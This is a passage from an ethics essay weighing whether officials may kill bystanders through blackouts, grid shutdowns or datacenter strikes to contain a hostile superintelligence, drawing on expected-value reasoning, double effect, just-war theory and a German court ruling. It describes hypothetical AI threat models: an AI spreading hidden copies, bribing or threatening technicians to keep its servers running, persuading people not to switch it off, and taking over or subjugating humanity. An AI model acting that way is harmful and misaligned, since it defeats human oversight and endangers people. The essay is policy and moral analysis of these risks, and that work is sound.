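His verification condition is much stricter than the test, which would let officials act once q passed about 24% if s = 0.2. He has good reason to ask for more, because checking first can save lives. If officials act at once with q = 0.5 and s = 0.2, they save 420 million more people than they kill, on average. If they could first find out for certain whether the threat was real, and contain it only if it was, the figure would rise to 620 million. But if the AI used the delay to spread, and s fell to 0.15,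 the figure would drop to 415 million, slightly worse than acting at once. Requiring very high confidence is therefore dangerous if officials can't reach it quickly.

### What future generations add

So far L has included only people alive today, which many philosophers think leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end human history. He expected most people to disagree. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so extinction now would cut off nearly all of civilisation's possible history.

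Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would regret all the happiness that never came to exist. People who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world would regret that the greatest achievements never happened.

Parfit seems to have been right about most people's reaction. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public versions of his comparison. In one version, the smaller catastrophe killed 80% of people, and fewer than a quarter of those asked thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater difference. This doesn't show that Parfit was wrong, but it should worry an official who wants to justify a blackout by its benefits to future people, because most of the people who would suffer in it may not share that priority.

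In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an *existential risk* as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential. He estimates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives.

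If L is 10¹⁶ lives and C is still 400 million, the break-even value of q × s drops from 4.9% to one in 25 million. Bostrom's larger estimates, which include space settlement and minds that run on computers, would lower it further. At that point the number of bystanders killed has almost no effect on the decision.

One way to resist this conclusion is to hold that making existing people better off matters more than creating new happy people, a view Sotala and Gloor describe in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). Someone who gives no weight to creating happy lives would still want to stop an AI from killing everyone, but for them L stays at about 8.2 billion and the threshold at about 4.9%.

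The other way is to question whether the long future would happen. Stopping one hostile AI does not stop people from building another or remove other dangers. If humanity faced a 20% chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last about five more centuries. At 8.2 billion lives per century, L would be about 41 billion and the threshold about 1%. Future people would still matter a lot, but so would 400 million deaths. The near-zero threshold therefore depends on the rather optimistic belief that humanity will probably be safe for a very long time once it gets past this emergency.

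Some reasons to care about the future aren't quantitative. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. This is a reason to accept greater sacrifices to prevent extinction, but officials can't use it to work out how much greater those sacrifices should be.

### The problem of tiny probabilities

A threshold of one in 25 million would justify almost anything. The statistician Olle Häggström gave an example in 2016, which the forum discussion *Is existential risk a useless category* quotes. The head of the CIA tells the American president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where this person is. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

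The arithmetic does support the president, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives is an expected loss of 10 billion, while Germany has about 84 million people. If only present people count, the expected loss is 8,200 lives, and the attack is monstrous by the same test. Officials who applied a threshold of one in 25 million to a rogue AI might have to black out continents whenever someone reported strange network traffic.

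Häggström struggled to find a flaw in Bostrom's reasoning, but was extremely uneasy about politicians taking it literally. He noted that destroying Germany would probably raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million, so even Bostrom's reasoning wouldn't justify the attack. But he wasn't sure that world leaders would understand this. He concluded that there are some things nobody may do, however much future value is at stake. This claim about what people owe to bystanders would limit the expected-harm test however large q and s were.

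Defenders of giving great weight to the future often reply that the real probabilities are not tiny. *Response to Torres' The Case Against Longtermism* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, and suggests that good policies might reduce existential risk by 1–10%. It adds that critics have long made the charge of justifying mass murder against every moral theory that judges acts by their results. The point about probabilities is quite a good one for containment, since with q = 0.5 and s = 0.2 a blackout is justified even if future people count for nothing. Officials who have to rely on astronomical numbers of future people therefore probably have a weak case. But this only makes the problem less common, because someone who accepts the near-zero threshold would still have to act on a one-in-a-million alarm.

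It is surprisingly hard to fix the theory. Imagine a measure that is certain to save a million people. A second measure would save ten million with a probability of 99.9%, and seems better. A third would save a hundred million with a probability 0.1% lower again. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after 14,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is less than one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must do one of the following:

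- It can be *reckless*, and give up any sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous.
- It can be *timid*, and sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minute increase in risk.
- It can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Some philosophers conclude that the reckless option, which they call *fanaticism*, is the least bad. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that anyone who rejects it must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Tarsney's *Against anti-fanaticism* (2024) shows that rejecting it in general conflicts with very plausible principles, including the principle that any outcome could be made better or worse.

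A natural way to avoid this conclusion is to put a ceiling on how good the future can be, so that a small enough chance of a wonderful future is never worth a large sacrifice. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes problems with this idea. With a ceiling, the value of saving people today would depend on how many happy civilisations exist elsewhere in the universe. If there are a great many, the ceiling also makes little difference, because anything people do on Earth changes the total so slightly that the value added is still nearly proportional to the good done.

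Others would replace the method of multiplying losses by probabilities. Tarsney's earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), proposes *stochastic dominance*. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. A blackout that kills 400 million people to remove a one-in-25-million risk does not dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing is far more likely to turn out well, but doing nothing does not dominate the blackout either. The rule alone would therefore let officials do either, and they would need some other reason to choose. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can then reasonably put it aside.

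Schwitzgebel's advice is probably the best available to officials, because they could not estimate such probabilities anyway. *Probing the Improbable* explains that when analysts judge a disaster extremely unlikely, most of the danger may come from the chance that their analysis is wrong. A figure of one in 25 million for a rogue AI would therefore mean very little. Acting against the AI would also carry tiny risks. For example, a pulse from a nuclear explosion might look like the start of a nuclear war, and if L is 10¹⁶ lives, even a minute chance of this could outweigh the benefit. The test is useful when q × s is several per cent and officials have evidence for both numbers, but below that level it mostly magnifies their guesses.

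### If containment could itself end civilisation

A long enough blackout might do more than kill people. Bostrom includes *unrecovered collapse* among existential catastrophes, meaning that humanity survives but loses much of its economy and technology for good. Let k be the chance that containment causes such a collapse, and count the collapse as being as bad as extinction. Officials should then contain only if

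q × s × L > C + k × L

With the original figures and s = 0.2, containment passes only if k is below about 5%. If L includes a vast number of future people, C hardly matters and the condition becomes q × s > k. The limit on k is then 10%, or 2.5% if s is 0.05. Counting future generations therefore makes the decision depend almost entirely on which choice leaves humanity more likely to have a future. This does not always favour drastic action, because a sufficiently destructive blackout could make that future less likely.

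Bostrom gives some reason to think k is small. He expects that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a global nuclear war, and he asks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse to explain why recovery would not happen. But Gruetzemacher points out that the world has never experienced the kind of supply-chain catastrophe a Class 2 shutdown might cause, because earlier economies did not depend on such fragile global networks. A hidden copy of the AI might also make a collapse permanent by returning whenever people restored the power.

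Containment could also damage the future without ending it. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% less valuable through permanent authoritarian control, which would be a net loss. The paper uses this example against *maxipok*, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, although Bostrom says the rule is not absolutely valid.

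Emergency powers could have the same effect. Suppose a blackout raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 70% to 80%, but the governments that order it never give up their emergency powers, and the future is 15% worse as a result. The expected value of the future would fall from 70% to 68% of what it could have been. An end date for those powers could therefore matter as much as a fairly large improvement in s.

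### Subjugation and outcomes worse than extinction

An AI might leave people alive but permanently powerless. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which an AI conserves humans as humans conserve giant pandas, and classifies this as an existential catastrophe. If only present people matter, L is harder to estimate in this case because nobody has to die. If people judged such a life to be half as bad as death, L would be equivalent to 4.1 billion deaths, and the threshold would double to about 9.8%.

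People had a similar argument during the Cold War about whether it was better to be "red than dead". McMahan (1986) thought this comparison was too narrow, mainly because it ignored nuclear war's effect on future generations. Future people could inherit a better world if a tyranny eventually fell, but they would never live at all if the war to prevent it killed everyone. That was a reason for caution about drastic action, but it is weaker against an AI that people could never remove. Officials should therefore be more willing to risk a ruinous blackout against a permanent ruler than against one that might weaken or be overthrown.

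Some outcomes could be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor define a *suffering risk* as one that would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They suggest that a superintelligence might cause this without cruelty. It might build huge numbers of worker programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them, or run detailed simulations of people to study them. Nobody knows whether such programs could be conscious, so these risks are even more speculative than extinction.

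If an AI threatened something twice as bad as extinction, L would double and the original threshold would fall to about 2.4%. Even a measure that might cause permanent collapse could be justified, since, as Bostrom observes, one existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one that was otherwise certain. But officials would need to know what the AI was going to do, and people who agreed about the facts could still disagree about the choice. Those who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture might accept a high risk of extinction to prevent a future full of suffering, whereas a classical utilitarian might accept some of that suffering for the sake of more happy lives. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce one of these risks without increasing the other. A blackout might not qualify if it left a damaged AI in control of the survivors.

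## The case against sacrificing bystanders

Häggström's remark that nobody may do certain things, however much is at stake, roughly expresses a common view about killing. On this view, officials can't justify a blackout just by showing that it would prevent more deaths than it caused. A patient on a ventilator has a right not to be killed, and she keeps it however many people would gain from her death. Philosophers call a theory *deontological* if it includes duties that hold even when breaking them would have a better result.

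Vernor Vinge's science fiction novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) contains an unusually clear example of the problem. As Minne (2019) recounts in *A Fire upon the Deep by Vernor Vinge*, information in the novel's galaxy can travel faster than light in the Beyond, where advanced civilisations live, but not in the Slow Zone. One of these civilisations accidentally releases a hostile superintelligence called the Blight. A small crew triggers a countermeasure that sends a wave out of the Slow Zone, eliminating the Blight and every civilisation of the Beyond in its path. Kara.Reviews' *Review of A Fire Upon the Deep* puts the Blight's victims in the trillions and the wave's in the billions, with whole planets left stranded. The reviewer thinks triggering the wave was probably necessary but probably not moral.

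Real officials would doubt whether the AI was hostile and whether their containment measure would work. In the novel both are certain, so the only question left is whether anyone may sacrifice people who had no part in the danger.

### Killing and letting die

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. A rescuer with one rope may throw it to two drowning people and leave a third to drown, but a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. If officials leave the power on and the AI kills everyone, they have failed to prevent deaths that the AI caused, whereas if they cut the power, they have killed people themselves.

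Cutting the power is more like letting people die than killing them if the officials who cut it were also the ones providing it. A doctor who moves a ventilator from a dying patient to one with a better chance lets the first patient die, whereas a stranger who walks in and switches it off kills him. A government that disabled another country's grid with a nuclear pulse (HEMP) would be like the stranger. One that shut down its own power stations would be a little more like the doctor, but its citizens have paid for their electricity and organised their lives around it. Officials would have a better excuse if the AI had already brought down the grid and they only delayed repairs to stop the AI from returning.

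The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes two more excuses that might help the officials. One is that they are only redirecting an existing threat. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five trapped workers, and someone can switch it onto a side track where it will hit one. Most people would allow this, and some philosophers explain why by saying that she only redirects the trolley. She would not be allowed to start a trolley rolling towards the one worker to save the five. A blackout is more like starting a new trolley, because its victims would die of cold, thirst or untreated illness, not from a redirected attack by the AI. Vinge's wave would also create a new threat.

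The other excuse is that the victims were about to die anyway. If a falling climber is dragging his rescuer down, the rescuer may cut the rope, because doing so only hastens a death that was already coming. Officials could use this excuse for a blackout if they knew the AI would otherwise kill everyone within days.

Critics think that distinctions like these have no moral importance, and that people who rely on them keep their own hands clean while the world gets much worse. The charge is more serious against officials than against a passer-by at a railway switch, who has no special duty to the workers. Officials are responsible for protecting the public, so "we only let it happen" is a poor defence, but the public also includes the people they would kill.

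### Deaths as a means and deaths as a side effect

The *doctrine of double effect*, which comes from Catholic moral thought, gives officials a more precise test. It separates harm that people intend from harm they only foresee. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Under the doctrine, only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

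The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives a traditional version, in which someone may cause a foreseen harm only if:

- the act is good in itself, or at least neutral
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one
- there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

Switching off a power station is morally neutral, since engineers do it for maintenance. Exploding a nuclear weapon above the atmosphere is harder to call neutral, even though the target would be equipment. Officials would also have the right intention, because they would want to stop computers and would be glad if everyone survived.

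One way to check whether the deaths are a means is to imagine that every bystander has a generator and plenty of food and water. If the plan would still work just as well, the deaths contribute nothing to it and are a side effect. By this test, deaths from an ordinary blackout are a side effect. So are the deaths from Vinge's wave, which would have destroyed the Blight just as surely if nobody else had lived in the Beyond.

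Double effect would not justify some kinds of containment. Suppose the AI pays or threatens technicians to keep its data centres running, and officials cut off a region's food and water until the technicians give up. The blackout would then have become a siege, with suffering as its means. Walzer (1977) argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* that double effect cannot justify starving a city, because the besiegers want the sight of dying civilians to force a surrender. More than a million civilians died in the siege of Leningrad, where German commanders ordered their artillery to fire on people trying to escape. Walzer thinks besiegers must at least let civilians leave. Officials who isolated a region to put pressure on its people would have the same duty.

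Cutting phone and internet connections to stop the AI from recruiting people is a harder case. Nobody has to die for it to work, so it passes the traditional test. But the philosopher Warren Quinn thought harm was harder to justify when it results from deliberately involving people in a plan that depends on their involvement. If a man dies because he can't call an ambulance, his death results from the isolation that officials deliberately imposed on him. On Quinn's version, it would probably take a larger benefit to justify his death than the same death in a power cut aimed at machines.

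Officials who ordered a long blackout would know that many people would die. Knowing this does not seem to be the same as intending the deaths, though some critics argue that anyone who foresees a death with certainty also intends it. Officials can be sure that patients will die and still have no use for their deaths. The two bomber pilots are equally certain of what their bombs will do. Certainty matters more to whether the officials have a serious enough reason to act. The theologian Peter Cataldo reports that the Catholic tradition considers how certain a harm is when weighing it, so a sure death needs more justification than a small risk of one.

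The doctrine is also hard to apply impartially. Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a harmful result intentional if they disapprove of it. Officials who have already decided that a blackout is right may therefore call the harm to its victims a side effect without looking closely at the plan.

Double effect is important in the ethics of war because of *noncombatant immunity*, the principle that nobody may attack people who take no part in the fighting. In *The Ethics of Armed Conflict*, Lango (2014) wants this principle to bind everyone who uses armed force, in large or small operations, and expects them to prove with clear and convincing evidence that they have met the conditions. This would plainly cover a HEMP strike but perhaps not an order to a power company, though it is hard to see why the order's victims should have less protection.

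Walzer thinks the doctrine of double effect is too lenient on soldiers, because it permits almost any bombing as long as they don't want civilians to die. He adds a duty to reduce the foreseeable harm, even at some risk to themselves. Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War, had to clear cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. He shouted a warning first, although German soldiers might have come out firing, and once a young woman came up the steps.

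In 1943, British and Norwegian planners sent commandos instead of bombers to destroy the Vemork plant in Norway, which made heavy water for Germany's atomic research. They chose commandos, though this was more dangerous for the attackers, because it was less likely to hurt civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. American planes later bombed the rebuilt plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians.

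Officials planning containment could send soldiers and engineers to seize data centres and pull out the cables before they blacked out the surrounding city. They would also owe people a warning, as armies do under the customary law of war unless circumstances rule it out. This would be difficult because the AI would hear the warning too, but officials could still give hospitals extra generator fuel in advance, which would reveal very little.

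Double effect therefore permits most blackouts if officials have a serious enough reason and have done what they can to limit the harm. People who think officials must refuse even under those conditions need a stronger principle.

### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

Germany's constitutional court adopted a rule against sacrificing bystanders in 2006. Three years earlier, an armed man had seized a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. The police evacuated the city centre. About half an hour later it became clear that he was confused and acting alone, and he landed after getting what he wanted.

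After this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law that allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop them. Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain, all of whom flew often, challenged the law, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

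The judges struck the law down. One reason was technical, since the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was about human dignity. In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, they reasoned that passengers and crew on a hijacked plane are helpless. A state that shot them down would be treating them as "mere objects" in an operation to rescue other people. The judges considered several defences of the law and rejected them all:

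- Passengers do not agree to being shot down by boarding a plane. The judges called this idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- Passengers do not become part of the hijackers' weapon. To treat them as part of it is to deny that they are people.
- It makes no difference that the passengers may be about to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it is left. Officials on the ground also could not usually be sure that the passengers were doomed.
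- The state must protect people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

They saw no such objection to shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board. The attackers would have created the need for force and could avoid it at any time by giving up their plan.

The judges described the passengers as people killed "as a means to save others". This is doubtful under the doctrine of double effect, because the air force would shoot down the plane even if it were empty, which makes the passengers' deaths a side effect. The judges' principle is therefore broader than a ban on killing people as a means. It forbids the state from authorising the deliberate killing of helpless, innocent people, even if their deaths contribute nothing to the rescue.

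This principle would count heavily against a law authorising a deadly blackout. A ventilator patient is as helpless as an airline passenger, and her use of the electricity grid does not mean she has agreed to die. People would not become part of the AI just because their laptops secretly held copies of it.

The judges were less strict about people on the ground whom falling wreckage might kill. The danger to them didn't make the law invalid, but the minister had to consider it in each case. Witnesses had told the court that the air force should not fire if doing so was certain to harm people in a densely populated area. Like the people on the ground, most people in a blackout would face a risk of death rather than almost certain death. But officials would know that a blackout across a continent would kill some people, so it would probably fail this looser standard too.

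The ruling did not decide whether someone who ordered or carried out a shoot-down anyway would be guilty of a crime. It also left open whether people have a duty to give up their lives if that is the only way to save their society from an attack meant to destroy it. The judges didn't have to answer the second question because hijackers who crash a plane do not threaten the existence of the state. A hostile superintelligence would threaten the state's existence, so the question would arise there.

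### When inaction would kill the bystanders too

The airliner analogy is weakest regarding the passengers' interests. Shooting down the plane saves only people on the ground, whereas containment is meant to save the bystanders too, and many of them would be more likely to survive if officials went ahead with it.

Suppose the threat is certainly real, and without a blackout there is a 50% chance that the AI kills everyone. A blackout would lower this to 30% but kill 5% of the population. For a person at average risk from the blackout, the chance of survival would rise from 50% to 66.5% (0.95 × 0.7). The blackout is like a dangerous operation on a patient who may well die without it, except that a surgeon would normally get the patient's consent first.

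But the risks are not equal. Let v be a particular person's chance of living through the blackout. The blackout improves her prospects only if 0.7 × v is more than 0.5, so v must be above about 71%. A healthy adult with a well and a full pantry should easily exceed that threshold. A ventilator patient with a 10% chance of living through the blackout would see her overall chance of survival drop from 50% to 7%. She is in the passengers' position, because officials would be taking away most of her chance of survival to improve everyone else's.

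As before, let r be the chance of catastrophe without containment and s the reduction that containment achieves. The blackout is then better for any person whose

v > (1 − r) / (1 − r + s)

If r is 98% and s is 20 percentage points, v only has to be above 9%. The ventilator patient's chance of survival rises from 2% to 2.2%, so even she gains slightly. If r is 100%, everyone with any chance of living through the blackout gains, so the case for refusing on the bystanders' behalf would be very weak. The German judges could still object that the blackout would take away the last days of some people's lives, but this is a much smaller complaint than being killed so that others can live.

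All of this assumes that the threat is real. If there is a 50% chance that it is not, everyone has at least a 50% chance of surviving without a blackout, other dangers aside, however deadly a real AI would be. Germany's pilots' association told the court that officials would usually have to guess a hijacker's aims until the very end. An AI's aims would probably be harder to guess.

The possible duty to die for one's society does not help the officials much either. The duty might apply to everyone here, because the threatened society would be humanity. But the judges were considering what people might owe the community and legal order they live in, and a person in another country has no such relationship with the government that cuts off her power.

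### Supreme emergency

Someone could still refuse ever to sacrifice bystanders. Kant endorsed a saying that means "do justice though the world perish", and a few philosophers still hold that certain duties have no exceptions. Others cannot accept this when the world might literally perish. They prefer *threshold deontology*, on which people must obey their duties until the consequences of doing so become bad enough, and then may do what is needed to avoid them. As Primoratz notes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, just-war theorists are divided in the same way over whether civilian immunity can be overridden in extreme cases.

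Walzer's idea of a *supreme emergency* is the best-known version. It requires a danger that is imminent, unusual and horrifying, and that leaders have no other reasonable way to avert. His example is Britain between 1940 and 1942, when Germany was winning everywhere and bombers were the only way to strike back. The bombers were so inaccurate that the government aimed at whole cities. A British study in 1941 found that, of the planes that attacked their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

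Walzer thinks bombing German civilians could be justified while a Nazi victory seemed close. Officials who had to black out a continent because they couldn't find the AI's computers would be in a similar position. But he insists that the civilians kept all their rights and that killing them was still a crime, so leaders who made this choice would have to accept the guilt.

He also thinks the emergency ended long before the bombing did. By July 1942 the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war and Britain had other ways to win, but most of the German civilians killed by the bombing died after that. A blackout could outlast its justification in the same way if officials kept the power off while they hunted for hidden copies. They would have to justify those extra months separately, based on the remaining danger.

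An AI about to exterminate humanity is at least as horrifying as anything Walzer had in mind. But on his theory officials might not need a supreme emergency to justify a blackout, because he requires one for deliberate attacks on civilians, and the deaths in a blackout would be a side effect. They would only have to take due care and keep the harm proportionate. Neu argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that leaders already face a supreme emergency when they have moral reasons to do something that will foreseeably kill innocent people. This seems the better rule for drastic containment. If a blackout would kill hundreds of millions of people, officials should not be held to a lower standard just because they don't intend those deaths.

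### Whether the threshold is arbitrary

The obvious difficulty for threshold deontology is where to put the threshold. If officials may kill an innocent person to save 1,000 people but not 999, they seem to need a reason for the difference. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander also points out that if 999 people are in danger, someone could make the killing permissible by putting one more person at risk. In the same way, officials just short of the threshold could reach it by letting the AI spread a little further. *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (Hurd, 2018) describes Alexander's broader worry that thresholds do not belong in the theory, and that its defenders add them only to escape embarrassing examples.

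A partial reply is that many useful distinctions have blurred edges. Nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest, but a million are enough. If any threshold exists, the death of everyone is surely above it. Walzer also justifies his threshold without relying on a particular number. He thinks people can live in a world where murders sometimes happen, but not in one where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred. Extinction and permanent subjugation are natural limits because no free community would remain in which anyone's rights could be respected. This reply is less helpful if the AI might kill only a tenth of humanity.

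Some philosophers use a sliding scale instead, on which a worse violation needs a larger benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this may amount to counting the harm people do more heavily than the harm they fail to prevent. Officials could build it into the expected-harm test by multiplying the deaths they would cause by a weight, m. With q as the probability that the threat is real, L as the lives at stake and C as the deaths from containment, they could act only if

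q × s × L > m × C

For L = 8.2 billion, the weight makes a great difference:

| Deaths from containment | Weight (m) | Minimum value of q × s |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 1 | 4.9% |
| 400 million | 10 | 49% |
| 400 million | 21 or more | Officials may never act |
| 4 million | 10 | 0.5% |
| 4 million | 100 | 4.9% |

A person who thinks killing is ten times as bad as letting die would therefore reject nearly every blackout that killed 400 million people, but could accept one that killed 4 million on fairly modest evidence. The Blight killed perhaps a thousand people for every one killed by the wave, so triggering the wave would be justified even if killing were several hundred times as bad as letting die. Nobody has a convincing way to choose this weight, but the table suggests that people who disagree about it could still agree on much less destructive measures.

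### The danger of abuse

Leaders might also declare a supreme emergency whenever it suited them. Walzer warns that talk of emergencies and crises is a way of getting people to accept brutality. Winston Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, which Britain did in April 1940, the day before Germany invaded the country. In Walzer's view, Britain was still hoping for a quick victory, not yet trying to avoid defeat. Churchill, whom Walzer largely admires, therefore misused the idea before the real emergency, and he continued to bomb cities after it was over.

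*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* also raises the problem that if the exception is available to everyone, a society's enemies can use it too. For example, a government might black out a rival's cities and claim that an AI was hiding there.

Lund (2011) replies in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* that Walzer's exception is very narrow and fits the rest of his theory. History does not entirely support this, since leaders can stretch narrow exceptions. But an absolute ban might not prevent abuse either. Officials who believed that everyone was about to die would probably ignore it, and a rule with strict conditions might restrain them more. The conditions would need to include an end date and an investigation afterwards, so that leaders who wrongly declared an emergency could expect to be held accountable.

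### Fairness and consent

Some bystanders have gained far more from AI than others. A country with no major AI developer and few data centres may have gained very little. A worldwide shutdown could still cut off its power, payments and food imports, and it might have fewer generators and smaller reserves than the countries that created the danger. Poorer people would not always be hurt more, because people who use little electricity have less to lose from a blackout.

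Walzer argues that even if a neutral country is selfish, or blind to a danger that threatens everyone, its people do not become "the resources of the righteous". He thinks others may override the country's rights only in a supreme emergency, and that the rights remain even then.

Fairness can conflict with saving the most lives. Suppose two blackouts would be equally effective. One would kill 1.2 million people in the countries that built and profited from the AI, and the other would kill a million people in countries that did neither. The expected-harm test favours the second blackout, but many people would think the first fairer. But a hospital patient in a rich country is no more to blame for the AI than a patient in a poor one. The benefits her country has received are a much stronger reason for it to pay more than for her to die.

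Real consent would settle many of these complaints, but officials could not ask billions of people during an emergency. Governments could agree on rules beforehand, perhaps by treaty, which would give their citizens at least some say. Under *contractualism*, a philosophical tradition, rules are justified only if no one could reasonably reject them. A ventilator patient could reasonably reject a rule that took away most of her chance of survival, but she would have much less reason to object if the same rule guaranteed her a generator and enough fuel. In the example with a 50% risk of extinction, raising her chance of living through the blackout from 10% to 80% would raise her overall chance of survival with a blackout from 7% to 56%, which is better than her 50% chance without one. Protecting the most vulnerable people can therefore determine whether officials are sacrificing them at all.

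People who choose containment should share its risks. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which put them in more danger but made their bombs more accurate. In Vinge's novel, the survivors of the crew that triggers the wave are stranded in the Slow Zone. Officials who exempted their own capital from a blackout, or moved their families somewhere with power, would give everyone else good reason to distrust their judgement.

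Some of the bystanders might be AI systems. Long, Sebo and Sims argue in *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025) that some safety measures would raise serious ethical questions if AI systems had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake. Shutting down data centres could then harm a huge number of systems that had done nothing wrong. But if their weights and memories survived in storage, people could restart them later, whereas a patient who dies cannot be revived. A HEMP that ruined the storage, or a search for hidden copies that wiped every disk, would be much worse. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* quotes an interview with the researcher Carl Shulman, who suggests that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems, so containment might protect them too. Since nobody knows whether any AI system has moral status,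 the possible harm to them is a good reason to keep backups but a weak reason to spare a data centre that the hostile system is using.

### Compensation and the liability of the builders

On some deontological theories, even when an emergency overrides a duty, people who break it may still have to apologise and compensate the victims. Officials could not compensate the dead, but they could support bereaved families and help survivors to rebuild. Paying $1 million for each of 400 million deaths would cost $400 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

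The people who built the AI have the clearest duty to contribute. The German judges allowed force against hijackers because the hijackers had created the need for it and could call off the attack. Developers probably did not intend the danger and could no longer stop it, so it would be hard to argue that officials may kill them. But they helped create the need for containment, so there is good reason to seize or destroy their property before anyone else's, and to make them pay for harm done by the blackout as well as by the AI. Walzer similarly holds Germany partly responsible for the deaths of French civilians in Allied raids, because it had forced French factories to work for its war effort.

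No company could pay more than a tiny part of the bill, and the developer might no longer exist when it came due. In Vinge's novel, the civilisation that released the Blight is one of the first to fall. For developers to pay a meaningful share, governments would have to collect the money while the companies are still solvent, and spend some of it in advance on generators and supplies to keep bystanders alive.

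## Using force before a superintelligence exists

A hostile AI that runs on millions of ordinary computers is hard to stop without hurting the people who depend on those computers. Before such an AI exists, the danger may be one developer's training run in a building whose location intelligence agencies already know. Supporters of early force want governments to intervene at that stage, preferably by treaty but by destroying the building if necessary.

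Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think people could stop an AI only before it became superintelligent. Afterwards it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. If they are right, drastic containment would kill bystanders without stopping the superintelligence. Even if a later blackout had a fair chance of working, there would still be a case for acting early, because destroying a data centre would directly kill far fewer people.

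### From a magazine essay to a draft treaty

Yudkowsky published the best-known version of this argument, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in TIME magazine in 2023. He called on governments to shut down every large cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He also wanted them to cap the computing power that anyone, including armies, could use for training, and to lower the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

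Some readers said this was a call for violence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay supporting a similar treaty, concedes that the treaty would rely on force but describes that force as "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government that knows exactly what will happen if it builds the cluster can decide not to.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute put the idea into legal language in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those of more than 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so a similar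 run would be banned. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or self-driving cars.

The draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They cite a trend of better algorithms cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations to train today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without anyone checking.

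They want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model or an AI that can do much of the work of AI research, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. It may already be getting too late for this. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the large role of coding agents in AI engineering could be the early stage of AI systems speeding up their own development.

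### What Article XII would allow

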